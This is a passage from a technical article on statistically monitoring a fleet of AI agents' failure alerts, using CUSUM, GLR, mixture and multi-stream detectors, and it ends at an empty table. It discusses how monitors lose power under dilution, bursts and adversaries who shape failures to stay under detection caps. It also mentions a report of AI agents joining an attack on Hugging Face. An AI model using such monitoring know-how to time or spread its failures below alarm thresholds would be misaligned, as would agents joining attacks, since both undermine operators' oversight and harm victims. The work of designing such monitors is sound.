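$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}, \qquad D = \lambda_1 \ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)$$

where $D$ is the information per day. Xie and colleagues credit Lorden with the lower bound for his own measure and Tze Leung Lai with the bound for Pollak's. The limit applies to every detector that uses the same counts, however sophisticated it is.

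The numerator, $\ln\gamma$, comes from the threshold. Without a shift, each test in CUSUM's series has at most a $1/\gamma$ chance of reaching a likelihood ratio of $\gamma$, by an inequality that goes back to Wald. CUSUM therefore runs at least $\gamma$ tests on average before a false alarm. Each test takes at least a day, so a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ is always high enough to give an average of at least $\gamma$ days before a false alarm. After a shift, the sum rises by an average of $D$ a day, so it reaches the threshold in about $\ln\gamma / D$ days.

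In the example, $D = 30\ln 1.5 - 10 = 2.16$. With $\gamma = 1{,}000$ days, the law gives a delay of $6.91/2.16$, or about 3.2 days. The table shows the law's delays in days for other rises and values of $\gamma$.

| Rise in the alert rate | Information per day | $\gamma$ = 100 days | $\gamma$ = 1,000 days | $\gamma$ = 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.097 | 48 | 71 | 95 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 12 | 18 | 25 |
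| 50% | 2.16 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100% | 7.73 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer, from one every 100 days to one every 10,000, only doubles the detection delay. The size of the shift matters far more. For small rises, the information per day grows roughly with the square of the rise, so halving the rise from 20% to 10% makes the delay about four times as long.

### Where the law goes wrong

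The law does not account for overshoot, the amount by which the sum exceeds the threshold when it crosses. One busy day can add three or four units of evidence, so the sum usually lands well above the threshold. Bartroff and Tartakovsky call Wald-type inequalities "very imprecise" for this reason. With a standard correction for overshoot, the example's threshold of 6.9 gives a mean time to false alarm of roughly 5,000 days, five times the 1,000 days guaranteed by the simple argument. A threshold of about 5.3 would be enough for a mean of 1,000 days. With that lower threshold, the alarm for the week of counts in the earlier CUSUM illustration would have come on day 6 instead of day 7.

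Overshoot also makes the delay longer than the threshold alone would suggest. For the 50% rise, the two effects happen to cancel almost exactly, and the average delay at $\gamma = 1{,}000$ stays close to 3.2 days. They cancel less well in other cases. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's detector on normally distributed data whose mean rises by one standard deviation. The first-order formula for that detector underestimates the delay by 2.8 steps when the probability of a false alarm is 12%, and by 3.9 steps when it is about six in a million. Over that range the simulated delay rises from 7 steps to 28, so the formula describes the growth well but is too low by a roughly constant amount.

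For small shifts the law can be much too gloomy. A closer approximation, based on David Siegmund's work, treats the sum as a random walk with small steps:

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{b - 1 + e^{-b}}{D}, \qquad \text{where } b \text{ solves } e^b - b - 1 = \gamma D$$

For the 10% rise at $\gamma = 1{,}000$, this gives about 38 days instead of 71. For the 50% rise, it gives 3.1 days, almost the same as the law gives.

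An operator who counts alerts once a day can't raise an alarm before the first day is over, so daily counting can't achieve the table's detection times of 0.6 and 0.9 days for a doubling. A simple limit of 36 alerts per day has a mean time to false alarm of about 1,240 days and detects a doubling in 1.3 days on average. Detecting a doubling in less than a day would require updating after each task or each alert.

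The law fails for a single agent because one agent produces too little evidence in 1,000 days. The agent provides 10,000 times less information per day than the fleet, so the formula gives a detection delay of about 87 years at $\gamma = 1{,}000$ days. Much shorter delays are possible. A rule that ignored the data and raised an alarm on day 1,000 would have the same mean time to false alarm and never take more than 1,000 days. A rule that waits for the agent's second alert also has $\gamma = 1{,}000$ days, and it takes 667 days on average to detect a shift.

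Shiryaev's version of the law makes the same point in another way. If $\alpha$ is the allowed probability of a false alarm and $\rho$ the daily chance of a shift, the delay is about

$$\frac{|\ln \alpha|}{D + |\ln(1 - \rho)|}$$

With both at 1%, the fleet's delay is about 2.1 days, and the alerts determine nearly all of it. For one agent, the formula gives a delay of 449 days, only ten days shorter than the delay under the rule that uses the prior alone.

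### How many failures happen before the alarm

Until the detector raises an alarm, the agents keep failing at the higher rate. In the example, the shift adds 10 failures a day (still assuming a perfect monitor), so a delay of 3.2 days means about 32 extra failures.

By the law, this number is the same for a fleet of any size. If each agent's baseline rate is $r_0$ and rises by a fraction $q$, a fleet of $N$ agents has $N r_0 q$ extra failures a day and an information per day of $N r_0\left[(1+q)\ln(1+q) - q\right]$. Multiplying the delay by the extra failures per day cancels both $N$ and $r_0$:

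$$\text{extra failures} \approx \frac{q \ln\gamma}{(1+q)\ln(1+q) - q}$$

For a 50% rise in the failure rate and $\gamma = 1{,}000$ days, a detector needs about 32 extra failures to detect the shift, whether the fleet has 100 agents or 10,000. The smaller fleet has one extra failure every 10 days, so detection takes about 319 days. The larger fleet has 10 a day, so detection takes 3.2 days. Failures provide the evidence for detection, and a larger fleet produces them faster.

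This is true only to first order. The closer approximation gives the fleet of 100 a delay of about 106 days and only 11 extra failures. The count is this low because the smaller fleet's detector raises alarms much more readily, not because it is better at detection. With $\gamma$ fixed at 1,000 days, the smaller fleet gets one false alarm per 200 baseline alerts, while the larger fleet gets one per 20,000.

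Measuring both the delay and the false-alarm limit in alerts removes the discrepancy. *Minimax Optimality in Robust Detection of a Disorder Time* (El Karoui, Loisel and Salhi, 2017) defines both by the number of events, for a Poisson process whose rate rises by a known proportion. A 2015 preprint of the same work, *Minimax Optimality in Robust Detection of a Disorder Time in Poisson Rate*, reports that CUSUM is still optimal. If both fleets allow one false alarm per 20,000 alerts and update continuously, they average the same number of extra failures before the alarm. But this limit is too strict for the fleet of 100, which would have one false alarm every 274 years.

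Smaller shifts can do more total harm before the alarm than larger ones. A 10% rise adds only two failures a day, but over the 38 days it takes to detect, that comes to about 75 extra failures, more than twice as many as for the 50% rise.

These are averages for a steady shift, and an attacker might make agents fail in a pattern that is harder to detect. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves a bound that covers every pattern. Its detector compares the baseline with a grid of higher rates and keeps the chance of any false alarm over a planned number of tasks below a fixed limit. Until the detector raises an alarm, the number of events above the baseline cannot exceed a cap that grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. The guarantee is weak for rare failures. Over a year of 73 million tasks, the cap for the example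 fleet is at least 6,000 excess alerts, compared with a baseline of 7,300 alerts.

### Choosing γ from costs

An operator can choose $\gamma$ by comparing the cost of a needless halt, $C_F$, with the cost of one day's delay, $C_D$. If a shift comes with probability $\rho$ each day, the average daily cost is about

$$\frac{C_F}{\gamma} + \rho\, C_D\, \frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

The first term is the cost of false alarms and the second the cost of slow detection. Setting the derivative with respect to $\gamma$ to zero gives the best value:

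$$\gamma^* = \frac{C_F\, D}{\rho\, C_D}$$

Suppose each failure costs \$1,000, so a day's delay costs \$10,000, and a needless halt costs \$100,000. If a 50% rise happens about every 100 days, the best mean time to false alarm, $\gamma$, is about 2,160 days, and detection takes about 3.5 days. The best $\gamma$ is longer if halts cost more, and shorter if shifts are more frequent or failures cost more.

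An operator who is unsure of the costs loses little by making false alarms rarer than necessary, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of $\gamma$. The average cost is about \$400 a day at the best $\gamma$ and \$436 at $\gamma = 10{,}000$ days, but \$1,213 at $\gamma = 100$ days.

Some organizations will find it easier to set a limit on false alarms than to assign them a penalty. For Shiryaev's detector, Veeravalli and Banerjee show that for each achievable limit on the probability of a false alarm, there is a penalty that gives the same threshold. It's worth working out whether the penalty implied by a chosen limit is reasonable.

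The detector will have the chosen $\gamma$ only if the model of normal behaviour is right. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used CUSUM on synthetic medical data to detect growing differences in a model's error rates between groups of patients. Whether it raised false alarms or missed shifts depended far more on which random cohort was generated than on which of 16 diseases the cohort represented. A threshold tuned on one cohort's shift-free data did not carry over to others. The test was early and used synthetic data, but the same could happen to an operator who tunes a detector on one quarter's alerts.

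### Many detectors multiply false alarms

An operator may want separate detectors for different customers, tools or kinds of failure. If 50 detectors each have a mean time to false alarm of 1,000 days, the operator gets a false alarm about every 20 days. A separate detector for each of the fleet's 10,000 agents would produce about 10 false alarms a day.

To get back to one false alarm per 1,000 days overall, each of the 50 detectors must be stricter, with a $\gamma$ of 50,000 days. If each had as many alerts as the example fleet, this would add $\ln 50 / D$, or 1.8 days, to the delay. But if the 50 detectors share the fleet's 20 alerts a day equally, each has one-fiftieth of the information per day, which delays detection of a shift that affects everyone far more than the stricter threshold does.

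Computer security has had this problem on a large scale. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (Bridges, Jamieson and Reed, 2017) studies a system whose roughly 2,500 models of network traffic together produced about 400,000 anomaly scores an hour over five hours. Each score measured how improbable one event was, and the system flagged events below a cutoff probability. The paper proves that if the models are accurate, the expected number of flags is at most the cutoff times the number of scores. For this system, the bound is 20,000 flags an hour at a cutoff of 5%, and 40 at a cutoff of 0.01%. The paper also uses the bound to check the models, because too many flags over time suggest that a model no longer fits the data.

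### Limits for short-lived shifts

The delays above apply to permanent shifts, where evidence keeps growing until the detector raises an alarm. If someone reverts a bad tool update the next morning, the evidence may stop growing before that happens. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* argues that the usual criteria may not suit such temporary shifts, since an alarm after the shift has ended can be nearly as bad as no alarm.

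Brandenberger and colleagues prove how large a short-lived change in the rate must be to be detected. They consider a Poisson process with a baseline rate $B$ and a jump of size $A$ that fades exponentially. Random fluctuations in the number of events over one unit of time are about $\sqrt{B}$. As $B$ grows, if $A$ becomes negligible compared with $\sqrt{B}$, no method can do much better than a coin toss at telling whether the jump happened. If $A$ becomes much larger than $\sqrt{B}$, their algorithm detects the jump with probability approaching 1 and almost never reports a jump that did not happen.

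The theorem covers only the two extremes, and the example fleet is between them. With a baseline of 20 alerts a day, the normal fluctuation $\sqrt{B}$ is about 4.5 alerts, so a one-day rise of 10 is 2.2 times the normal fluctuation. The Shewhart limit of 34 alerts would miss this rise about three times in four.

Shifts this short are easier to detect in a larger fleet, because the number of extra alerts grows in proportion to fleet size while random fluctuations grow only with its square root. If the failure rate rises by 10% for one day, a three-standard-deviation limit would detect the rise about 1% of the time with 10,000 agents and about 92% with a million.

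The algorithm doesn't need to be given the baseline in advance. The simplest version compares the number of events in a short window with the number in the window just before, and reports a change if the difference is too large. More elaborate versions fit a curve to recent events and extend it forwards, so a gradual rise in workload does not look like a jump. This only works if the baseline is smooth. If the fleet's workload swings sharply from hour to hour, a burst of failures has to be larger to be detected.

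## What changes when only some agents shift, or when agents fail together?

The delays calculated so far assume that a shift affects every agent and that agents fail independently. Real fleets are likely to break both assumptions. A faulty tool update affects only the agents that use the tool, which makes the shift harder to see in the total. Agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same days, which makes the total more variable than a Poisson count.

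### One group in a hundred

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 agents handle refunds, and that a change to the refund tool makes them six times as likely to fail. These agents used to account for 0.2 alerts a day between them and now account for 1.2. The fleet's total rises only from 20 to 21. With a mean time to false alarm $\gamma$ of 1,000 days, the delay law gives

$$D = 21\ln\frac{21}{20} - 1 \approx 0.0246, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{6.91}{0.0246} \approx 281 \text{ days}$$

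The closer approximation for small shifts gives about 98 days, and even that assumes a detector designed for a rise of exactly one alert a day. The CUSUM designed for a 50% rise has a break-even count of 24.7 alerts a day, so an average of 21 is evidence against a shift. That detector would take roughly 300 days to raise an alarm, and only a chance run of high counts would trigger it.

Now suppose that each alert carries a label for the kind of work, and that the operator already suspects the refund agents. Their own count goes from 0.2 to 1.2 a day, which gives

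$$D = 1.2\ln 6 - 1 \approx 1.15, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{6.91}{1.15} \approx 6 \text{ days}$$

More often the operator doesn't know which group to suspect. With 100 such groups, the operator can run a detector on each, but each detector then needs a $\gamma$ of 100,000 days to keep the overall figure at 1,000. The numerator rises to $\ln 100{,}000$, or 11.5, and the delay to about 10 days. Not knowing which group has the problem therefore adds only four days to the delay, while having no labels adds months.

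Dilution is so expensive because the total's information falls with the square of the affected share. If a share $f$ of the agents has its failure rate rise by a fraction $q$, and $fq$ is small, the information per day is about

$$D_{\text{total}} \approx \frac{\lambda_0 (fq)^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{group}} = f\lambda_0\left[(1+q)\ln(1+q) - q\right]$$

Halving the number of affected agents makes a shift take about four times as long to detect from the total count, but only twice as long from the affected group's own count.

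The labels help only if they match the cause. If the 100 affected agents are spread evenly across customer groups, every group's count rises by 5%, the same as the total. Agent identifiers can still help, because the affected agents will produce more repeat alerts. Over 60 days at the baseline, the example fleet produces about 72 pairs of alerts from the same agent, with a standard deviation of about 9. The shift adds 25 pairs, or 2.7 standard deviations. The total number of alerts over those 60 days rises from 1,200 to 1,260, or only 1.7 standard deviations. However, agents that always do riskier work also produce repeat alerts, so the operator would need to allow for differences in risk.

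### Combining many streams

In the statistical literature, each group's sequence of counts is called a stream. One way to combine streams is to add up their log-likelihood ratios each day and run a single CUSUM on the sum. When all the streams are Poisson with the same two rates, this is the same as running CUSUM on the fleet's total. Xie and Siegmund (2012) explain in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* that this method can fail after a partial shift because the unchanged streams pull the sum down. If the detector assumes a sixfold rise in all 100 groups, the refund group adds 1.15 a day on average, but each of the other 99 subtracts 0.64. The sum falls by about 62 a day, so the detector has almost no chance of finding the shift.

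Yajun Mei proposed running a separate CUSUM on each stream and adding up the results. No CUSUM can fall below zero, so unchanged streams can't cancel the evidence from the others, although they still add noise. The method also works when streams shift on different days, which suits an operator who rolls out a new model version to a few customers at a time.

The opposite approach is to look only at the stream with the largest CUSUM, as the 100 refund-style detectors do. This excludes the noise from the other streams, but also their evidence.

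A compromise is to count only strong evidence. Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016), in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, call this "SUM-shrinkage". If $W_k$ is the CUSUM of stream $k$, the version known as soft thresholding raises an alarm when

$$\sum_k \max(W_k - b,\ 0) \ge a$$

Each stream contributes only its excess over the bar $b$, or nothing if it is below the bar. Another version adds the $r$ largest CUSUMs. The paper compares these methods on 100 simulated streams of normally distributed data. The mean of each affected stream rises by one standard deviation, and every method has a mean time to false alarm of about 5,000 steps. The table gives the average delay in steps.

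| Streams affected | Largest CUSUM | Sum of all CUSUMs | Sum of the ten largest | Soft threshold, $b$ = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 | 52.1 | 34.1 | 25.2 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 21.8 | 15.5 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

The largest CUSUM is best when a single stream shifts, and the sum is best when 20 or more do. The paper's text also recommends the largest CUSUM for three affected streams, but its results show that the soft threshold does better. An operator who doesn't know how many streams a problem will affect has good reason to choose the soft threshold. When one stream shifts, it is only two steps slower than the best method, and it never does as badly as the sum does when one stream shifts or the largest CUSUM does when all 100 shift.

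Xie and Siegmund reach a similar rule by a different route. They assume that each stream has a probability $p_0$ of being affected, independently of the others. If $\ell_n$ is the log-likelihood ratio of stream $n$ since a possible starting day, the combined evidence is

$$\sum_n \ln\left(1 - p_0 + p_0\, e^{\ell_n}\right)$$

In practice, the detector replaces any negative $\ell_n$ with zero, calculates this sum for each possible starting day, and keeps the largest. With $p_0 = 1\%$, a stream with $\ell_n = 2$ adds only 0.06, while one with $\ell_n = 10$ adds 5.4. A large $\ell_n$ counts in full except for a fixed deduction of $-\ln p_0$, here 4.6, so this mixture statistic behaves much like a soft threshold with the same $b$ as in the table.

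Unlike Mei's sum, the mixture assumes that all affected streams shift at the same time, and it detects the shift faster when they do. In Xie and Siegmund's simulations, also with 100 streams and one false alarm per 5,000 steps, a mixture with $p_0 = 10\%$ detected a shift in ten streams after 6.7 steps, compared with 9.6 for the sum of CUSUMs and 12.6 for using only the largest stream. When the shift affected one stream, the mixture was slower than using only the largest stream, at 31.6 steps compared with 25.5.

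The choice of $p_0$ can have little effect on detection time. When three streams shifted, detection took 14.3 steps with $p_0$ set to 10% and 14.2 with the correct 3%. For very rare or very widespread shifts, the paper suggests running two mixtures side by side and acting on whichever raises an alarm first. With 400 streams and one affected, a pair with $p_0$ of 2% and 33% took 17.8 steps, compared with 23.3 for a single mixture with 10%.

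*Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014) notes that $p_0$ in Xie and Siegmund's rule isn't really the share of affected streams, and proposes another mixture whose parameter does represent that share. For operators who know only an upper limit on the share, it suggests using half that limit, which would be 2.5% if at most five of 100 groups could be affected.

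All of these methods need a count for each group. The sum and the largest stream then need only one stored number per group, while the mixture needs recent counts because it searches over starting days. Xie and Siegmund search back at most 200 steps, so an operator with 100 groups would have to keep only 20,000 daily counts. Liu and colleagues consider keeping recent counts too heavy for large systems, but storage would become a problem only with far more groups or much more frequent updates.

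The simulations use independent, normally distributed data, whereas a refund-sized group has one alert every five days, and each alert raises its CUSUM by 1.79 in a single jump. The ranking of the methods probably also holds for alert counts, but the delays, which are measured in steps, do not.

### Votes instead of counts

Sometimes nobody can collect the groups' counts in one place, for instance because the groups belong to different companies. Each group can then run its own detector and report only whether it has raised an alarm. Whoever receives the reports has to decide how many alarms justify one for the whole fleet.

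*Bandwidth and Energy Efficient Decentralized Sequential Change Detection* (2012) describes two extremes, acting on the first report and waiting until all groups report at the same time. Acting on the first report suits problems that start in one place. *One shot schemes for decentralized quickest change detection* (2008) shows that this approach is asymptotically optimal when streams may change at different times and the aim is to detect the earliest change. Waiting for all groups is asymptotically optimal when every stream shifts, but it can fail badly if even one doesn't.

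For cases in between, the centre can wait for $L$ reports. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (2016) studies this for networks in which some sensors may send false reports. Its voting rule raises an alarm when $L$ local CUSUMs are above their thresholds at the same time. This rule has the shortest possible delay, to first order, when $L$ equals the number of affected streams. If $L$ is larger, the centre has to wait for a false local alarm from an unaffected stream.

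When only one group shifts, the wait for a fleet alarm can be very long. Suppose the centre raises an alarm once two of the 100 groups have reported, and it keeps every report it receives. For false fleet alarms to average one per 1,000 days, each local detector needs a mean time to false alarm of about 50,000 days. If only the refund group shifts, its report arrives after about nine days. The centre then waits another 500 days on average for a false report from one of the other 99 groups.

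False local alarms in independent groups rarely overlap, so counting only reports that coincide, rather than continuing to count past ones, lets each group use a lower threshold and report sooner. But if all groups share a model, a temporary problem with that model can push many local detectors over their thresholds together, and requiring reports to coincide then offers little protection against a false alarm.

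The centre can also count votes only within a selected set. *Syndrome-based Fusion Rules in Heterogeneous Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2024) describes such a rule for sensors of different types. An operator might select the groups that have received an update. Bayraktar, Ekren and He (2026), in *Mean-field optimal stopping with endogenous quantile cutoffs*, fix the required share of reports and ask when each local detector should report. Most earlier work instead starts from a standard local rule, such as CUSUM, and looks for the best way to combine the reports.

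Groups that can share a little more than a yes or no should do so. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, each stream sends its CUSUM value to the centre only when the value exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 2.3, at most 10% of streams transmit at a typical moment before a shift. The detection delay is 50.6 steps when the shift affects one stream, 8.2 when it affects ten and 2.4 when it affects all 100, almost the same as when every stream reports at every step.

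### Bursts and false alarms

Failures that come in bursts, even when nothing has permanently changed, make alert counts overdispersed, meaning that their variance is larger than their mean.

Suppose the example fleet's 20 alerts a day come from an average of five independent incidents, each causing four alerts. The mean is still 20, but the variance is $5 \times 4^2 = 80$ instead of 20. Any day with nine or more incidents crosses the Shewhart limit of 34 alerts, so false alarms occur about once in 15 days rather than once in 370.

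Milder dependence also matters. Suppose that each day every agent's failure probability is multiplied by the same random factor, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10%. Variation in the factor adds $(0.1\lambda)^2$ to the ordinary Poisson variance, so

$$\text{Var}(X) = \lambda + 0.01\lambda^2$$

For the example fleet, the variance rises from 20 to 24. If the factor follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for such models, the limit of 34 alerts now gives a false alarm about once in 167 days. A CUSUM that would run for 1,000 days before a false alarm under the Poisson model now runs for about 300.

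A larger fleet makes the Poisson model less accurate. With 100,000 agents and 200 alerts a day, the variance of the daily count is 600, not the 200 that the Poisson model predicts. The count would cross a three-standard-deviation limit based on that model on about one day in 570 if the model were right, but on about one day in 21 with the shared fluctuation.

### A ceiling on information

The shared fluctuation also limits what an operator can gain from running more agents. If the counts are roughly normal, the information per day is about half the squared rise in the mean divided by the variance. For a rise by a fraction $q$, this gives

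$$D \approx \frac{(q\lambda)^2}{2(\lambda + 0.01\lambda^2)} = \frac{q^2\lambda}{2(1 + 0.01\lambda)}$$

Doubling the fleet nearly doubles the information when $\lambda$ is small, but as $\lambda$ grows, the information approaches a ceiling of $q^2/0.02$, which doesn't depend on fleet size. For a 50% rise, the ceiling is 12.5 a day. The information reaches half its ceiling at 100 alerts a day, or 50,000 agents. The delays in the table are for a 10% rise, with $\gamma$ set to 1,000 days.

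| Agents | Information per day, 50% rise, independent agents | Same, with shared fluctuation | Delay in days, 10% rise, independent agents | Same, with shared fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 69 | 83 |
| 50,000 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 14 | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 11.9 | 0.7 | 14.5 |
| 10,000,000 | 2,500 | 12.4 | 0.07 | 13.9 |

These figures are approximate. The exact Poisson information for the smallest fleet is 2.16 rather than 2.5, and with a gamma-distributed factor the ceiling is about 9.5 rather than 12.5. Either way, an operator could detect a 50% rise within about a day. The ceiling matters for small shifts, because detecting a 10% rise would take about two weeks or not much less, however many agents there are.

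An operator could easily overlook the dependence that causes this. In the example, the correlation between two agents' daily alert counts is only 0.00002, far too small to detect by comparing individual agents. But 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs, and together their correlations increase the variance of the total count by a fifth.

The calculation also assumes that each day's factor is independent of the previous day's. If bad days come in runs, averaging over several days removes less of the noise. With a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next, the long-run variance of the shared factor is $(1 + 0.8)/(1 - 0.8) = 9$ times as large as with independent days. Even an unlimited fleet would then need about four months to detect a 10% rise.

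Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a floor of the same form for a different problem. They consider $N$ monitors that take noisy readings of one agent's risk level. If each reading has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $r$, the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

As $N$ grows, this variance approaches $r\sigma^2$ rather than zero. Their example is a fifth monitor that adds almost nothing because it reads the same audit log as the other four. They stress that this floor slows detection but does not make it impossible. Their result is about errors shared by monitors, not failures shared by agents. Their paper is also preliminary, and its parameters are purely illustrative. It supports the algebra behind the limit but gives no evidence about how strongly real agents' failures are correlated.

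Comparing groups can avoid the ceiling when only some agents shift. A factor that multiplies every group's rate equally leaves each group's share of the alerts unchanged. In the refund example, the affected group's share rises from 1% to 5.7%, whether the day is good or bad for the fleet. Liu and colleagues recommend a more general version, in which one models the normal relationships between streams and monitors deviations from them. Neither approach helps when the whole fleet shifts, because the shift then looks like a change in the shared factor.

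### When one failure causes another

Agents can also influence one another directly, for example when one passes a faulty plan to others or writes a bad instruction into a shared file. Xie and colleagues give social networks as an example of this kind of dependence, because users respond to their own past activity and to their friends. A burst of failures that spreads among agents in this way may be exactly what the operator wants to detect, as when hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

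A Hawkes process is a standard model for events that trigger further events. Its main parameter is the branching ratio $\eta$, the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. If spontaneous alerts arrive at a rate of $\nu$ a day and $\eta$ is below 1, the long-run alert rate is

$$\lambda = \frac{\nu}{1 - \eta}$$

With $\nu = 10$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the fleet has its usual 20 alerts a day, half of them spontaneous. If $\eta$ rises to two-thirds, the total rises to 30, although spontaneous failures are no more common than before. An operator who sees only the total can't tell this from a 50% rise in spontaneous failures. A rise in $\eta$ calls for limiting contact between agents, while a rise in spontaneous failures calls for fixing whatever causes them.

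The counts also become far more variable as the branching ratio $\eta$ rises. Over long periods, the variance of a Hawkes process's count is $1/(1-\eta)^2$ times its mean, which is 4 times at $\eta = 0.5$ and 400 times at $\eta = 0.95$. Once $\eta$ reaches 1, there is no stable rate. The normal alert rate is therefore hard to establish for a fleet close to runaway growth. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a fleet and found rates within 1% of the formula for the rate at lower branching ratios, but they left out $\eta = 0.95$ because the estimates varied too much.

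In the paper's model, dividing a fleet into $m$ separate blocks reduces $\eta$ to $\eta/m$. A fleet with $\eta = 1.5$ would be unstable, but splitting it in two would reduce $\eta$ to 0.75. This assumes that all agents are alike and interact equally. The paper adds that it is hard to estimate which agents influence which others from correlated events, especially near the point of instability. A broken tool and a spreading bad instruction can produce similar bursts, so the operator may need records of messages or shared files to tell them apart.

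### Adapting the detector

The simplest remedy for bursts is to count incidents instead of alerts, grouping alerts that share an obvious cause, such as the same error from the same tool within an hour. If the fleet's 20 alerts a day come from five incidents of four alerts each, a 50% rise takes incidents from 5 to 7.5 a day. The information per day is then 0.54, and the delay at $\gamma = 1{,}000$ is about 13 days. This is four times the delay for independent alerts, because four alerts from one incident are no more informative than one.

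Operators who only count incidents can miss a shift that makes incidents larger. In the Hawkes example, when $\eta$ rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the number of separate bursts stays at 10 a day, but their average size grows from two alerts to three. Operators who expect agents to influence one another should therefore monitor both the number and the size of bursts.

When alerts can't be grouped, the operator can replace the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial, which describes a Poisson count whose mean varies from day to day according to a gamma distribution. Its variance is $\lambda + \lambda^2/r$, so the 10% fluctuation corresponds to $r = 100$. If $r$ stays the same after the shift, a day with $X_t$ alerts contributes

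$$\ell_t = X_t \ln\frac{\lambda_1(r + \lambda_0)}{\lambda_0(r + \lambda_1)} - r\ln\frac{r + \lambda_1}{r + \lambda_0}$$

For the example fleet, each alert adds 0.325 instead of 0.405, because a high count may now just reflect a bad day. The information per day falls from 2.16 to 1.76, and the delay rises from 3.2 to 3.9 days. The operator can estimate $r$ from past counts as $\lambda^2/(\text{variance} - \lambda)$. The model treats each day as independent, so it still raises too many false alarms if bad days come in runs.

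Block resampling accounts for such runs without assuming a particular distribution. The operator cuts a period of normal history into blocks, such as weeks, and draws blocks at random to build many long artificial histories. The operator then runs the detector on these histories to measure how often it raises a false alarm, and adjusts the threshold until that rate is acceptable. Days keep their original order only within a block, so the blocks should be longer than a typical run of bad days.

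Xie and Siegmund shorten their simulations, which would otherwise have to run until an alarm, by using the fact that the time to a false alarm is approximately exponential in their setting. If that also holds for the fleet, a detector with $\gamma = 1{,}000$ days has a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 105 days. The operator can therefore simulate 105 days many times and choose the threshold that gives an alarm in 10% of the runs.

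Resampling can only reuse what is in the history. A year of data contains 52 weekly blocks, and if none of them includes a major outage of a shared tool, no artificial history will include one either. The detector's real mean time to false alarm could then be much shorter than the simulated one.

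## What can be done when the normal alert rate and the size of the shift are unknown?

To set up a CUSUM, an operator has to estimate the normal alert rate and guess the rate after the shift. A bad guess about the size of the shift slows detection. An error in the normal rate changes how often false alarms occur, and the operator may not find out for years.

### A rise of unknown size

A CUSUM designed for a 50% rise is slow to detect smaller rises, because counts below 24.7 a day reduce its sum. The table gives approximate average delays in days, with every threshold set so that the mean time to false alarm $\gamma$ is 1,000 days.

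| Actual rise | CUSUM designed for 10% | Designed for 20% | Designed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 46 | 100 |
| 20% | 15 | 13 | 21 |
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Designing a CUSUM for too small a rise delays detection by a day or two when the rise turns out to be large, whereas designing for too large a rise can delay it by two months when the rise turns out to be small. An operator who can run only one CUSUM should therefore lean towards designing for a small rise, provided that the baseline is well known.

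The generalised likelihood ratio, or GLR, removes the need to choose. It uses whichever raised rate fits the counts best. If the fleet has had $a$ alerts since a possible starting day and the baseline predicts $b$, the best-fitting rate is $a/b$ times the baseline. When $a$ is larger than $b$, the evidence for a rise is

$$a\ln\frac{a}{b} - (a - b)$$

The detector calculates this evidence for every possible starting day and raises an alarm when the largest value reaches a threshold. Twenty days with 24 alerts each give $a = 480$, $b = 400$ and evidence of 7.5, while a CUSUM designed for a 50% rise would still be at zero. But the GLR needs a higher threshold than a single CUSUM because random variation in the counts has more ways to produce a large value.

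Checking every starting day also takes more work each day the fleet runs. *Poisson-FOCuS* (Ward, Dilillo and colleagues, 2022) solves this problem for satellites that look for gamma-ray bursts. Its algorithm gives the same answer as running a Poisson CUSUM for every possible size of rise at once. It drops a starting point when an earlier one has at least as high a ratio of actual to expected counts, because the later one can never overtake it. Without a shift, the average number of starting points left after $T$ steps is between $\frac{1}{2}\ln T$ and $\frac{1}{2}(\ln T + 1)$, so after 1,000 days an operator would keep about four on average. On eight days of data from the Fermi space telescope, the algorithm found all six bursts that Fermi's own software had caught. It also found one event that the software had missed but that matched a catalogue of bursts, and one uncertain event.

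A mixture detector runs several detectors, each designed for a different size of shift, and averages their statistics before taking logarithms. With three equally weighted detectors, the average reaches 1,000 by the time the largest statistic reaches 3,000. The mixture therefore adds at most about $\ln 3 / D$ to the delay, where $D$ is the information per day. If the three detectors are designed for rises of 10%, 20% and 50%, the added delay is at most about 11 days for a 10% rise, 3 days for a 20% rise and half a day for a 50% rise. The 2022 review *Sequential change-point detection* notes that the number of detectors a mixture needs depends on the threshold and on the gap between the rates before and after the shift.

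Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, prefer mixtures to the GLR because a mixture keeps a simple guarantee on false alarms with a threshold of $\gamma$. The GLR takes the maximum over sizes, which generally loses this guarantee, so the operator has to find its threshold by simulation or approximation. A running estimate of the raised rate also keeps the guarantee if each day's estimate uses only earlier days' counts.

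### A baseline estimated from history

Thirty days at the baseline rate of 20 alerts a day give about 600 alerts, so the estimated rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{20/30}$, or about 0.8 alerts a day. Suppose the operator's estimate is 20 and the threshold is set correctly for that rate. The table shows roughly how many days the detector would run before a false alarm if the true rate were one standard error below the estimate, or one or two above it.

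| True baseline | CUSUM designed for a 50% rise | Designed for a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|
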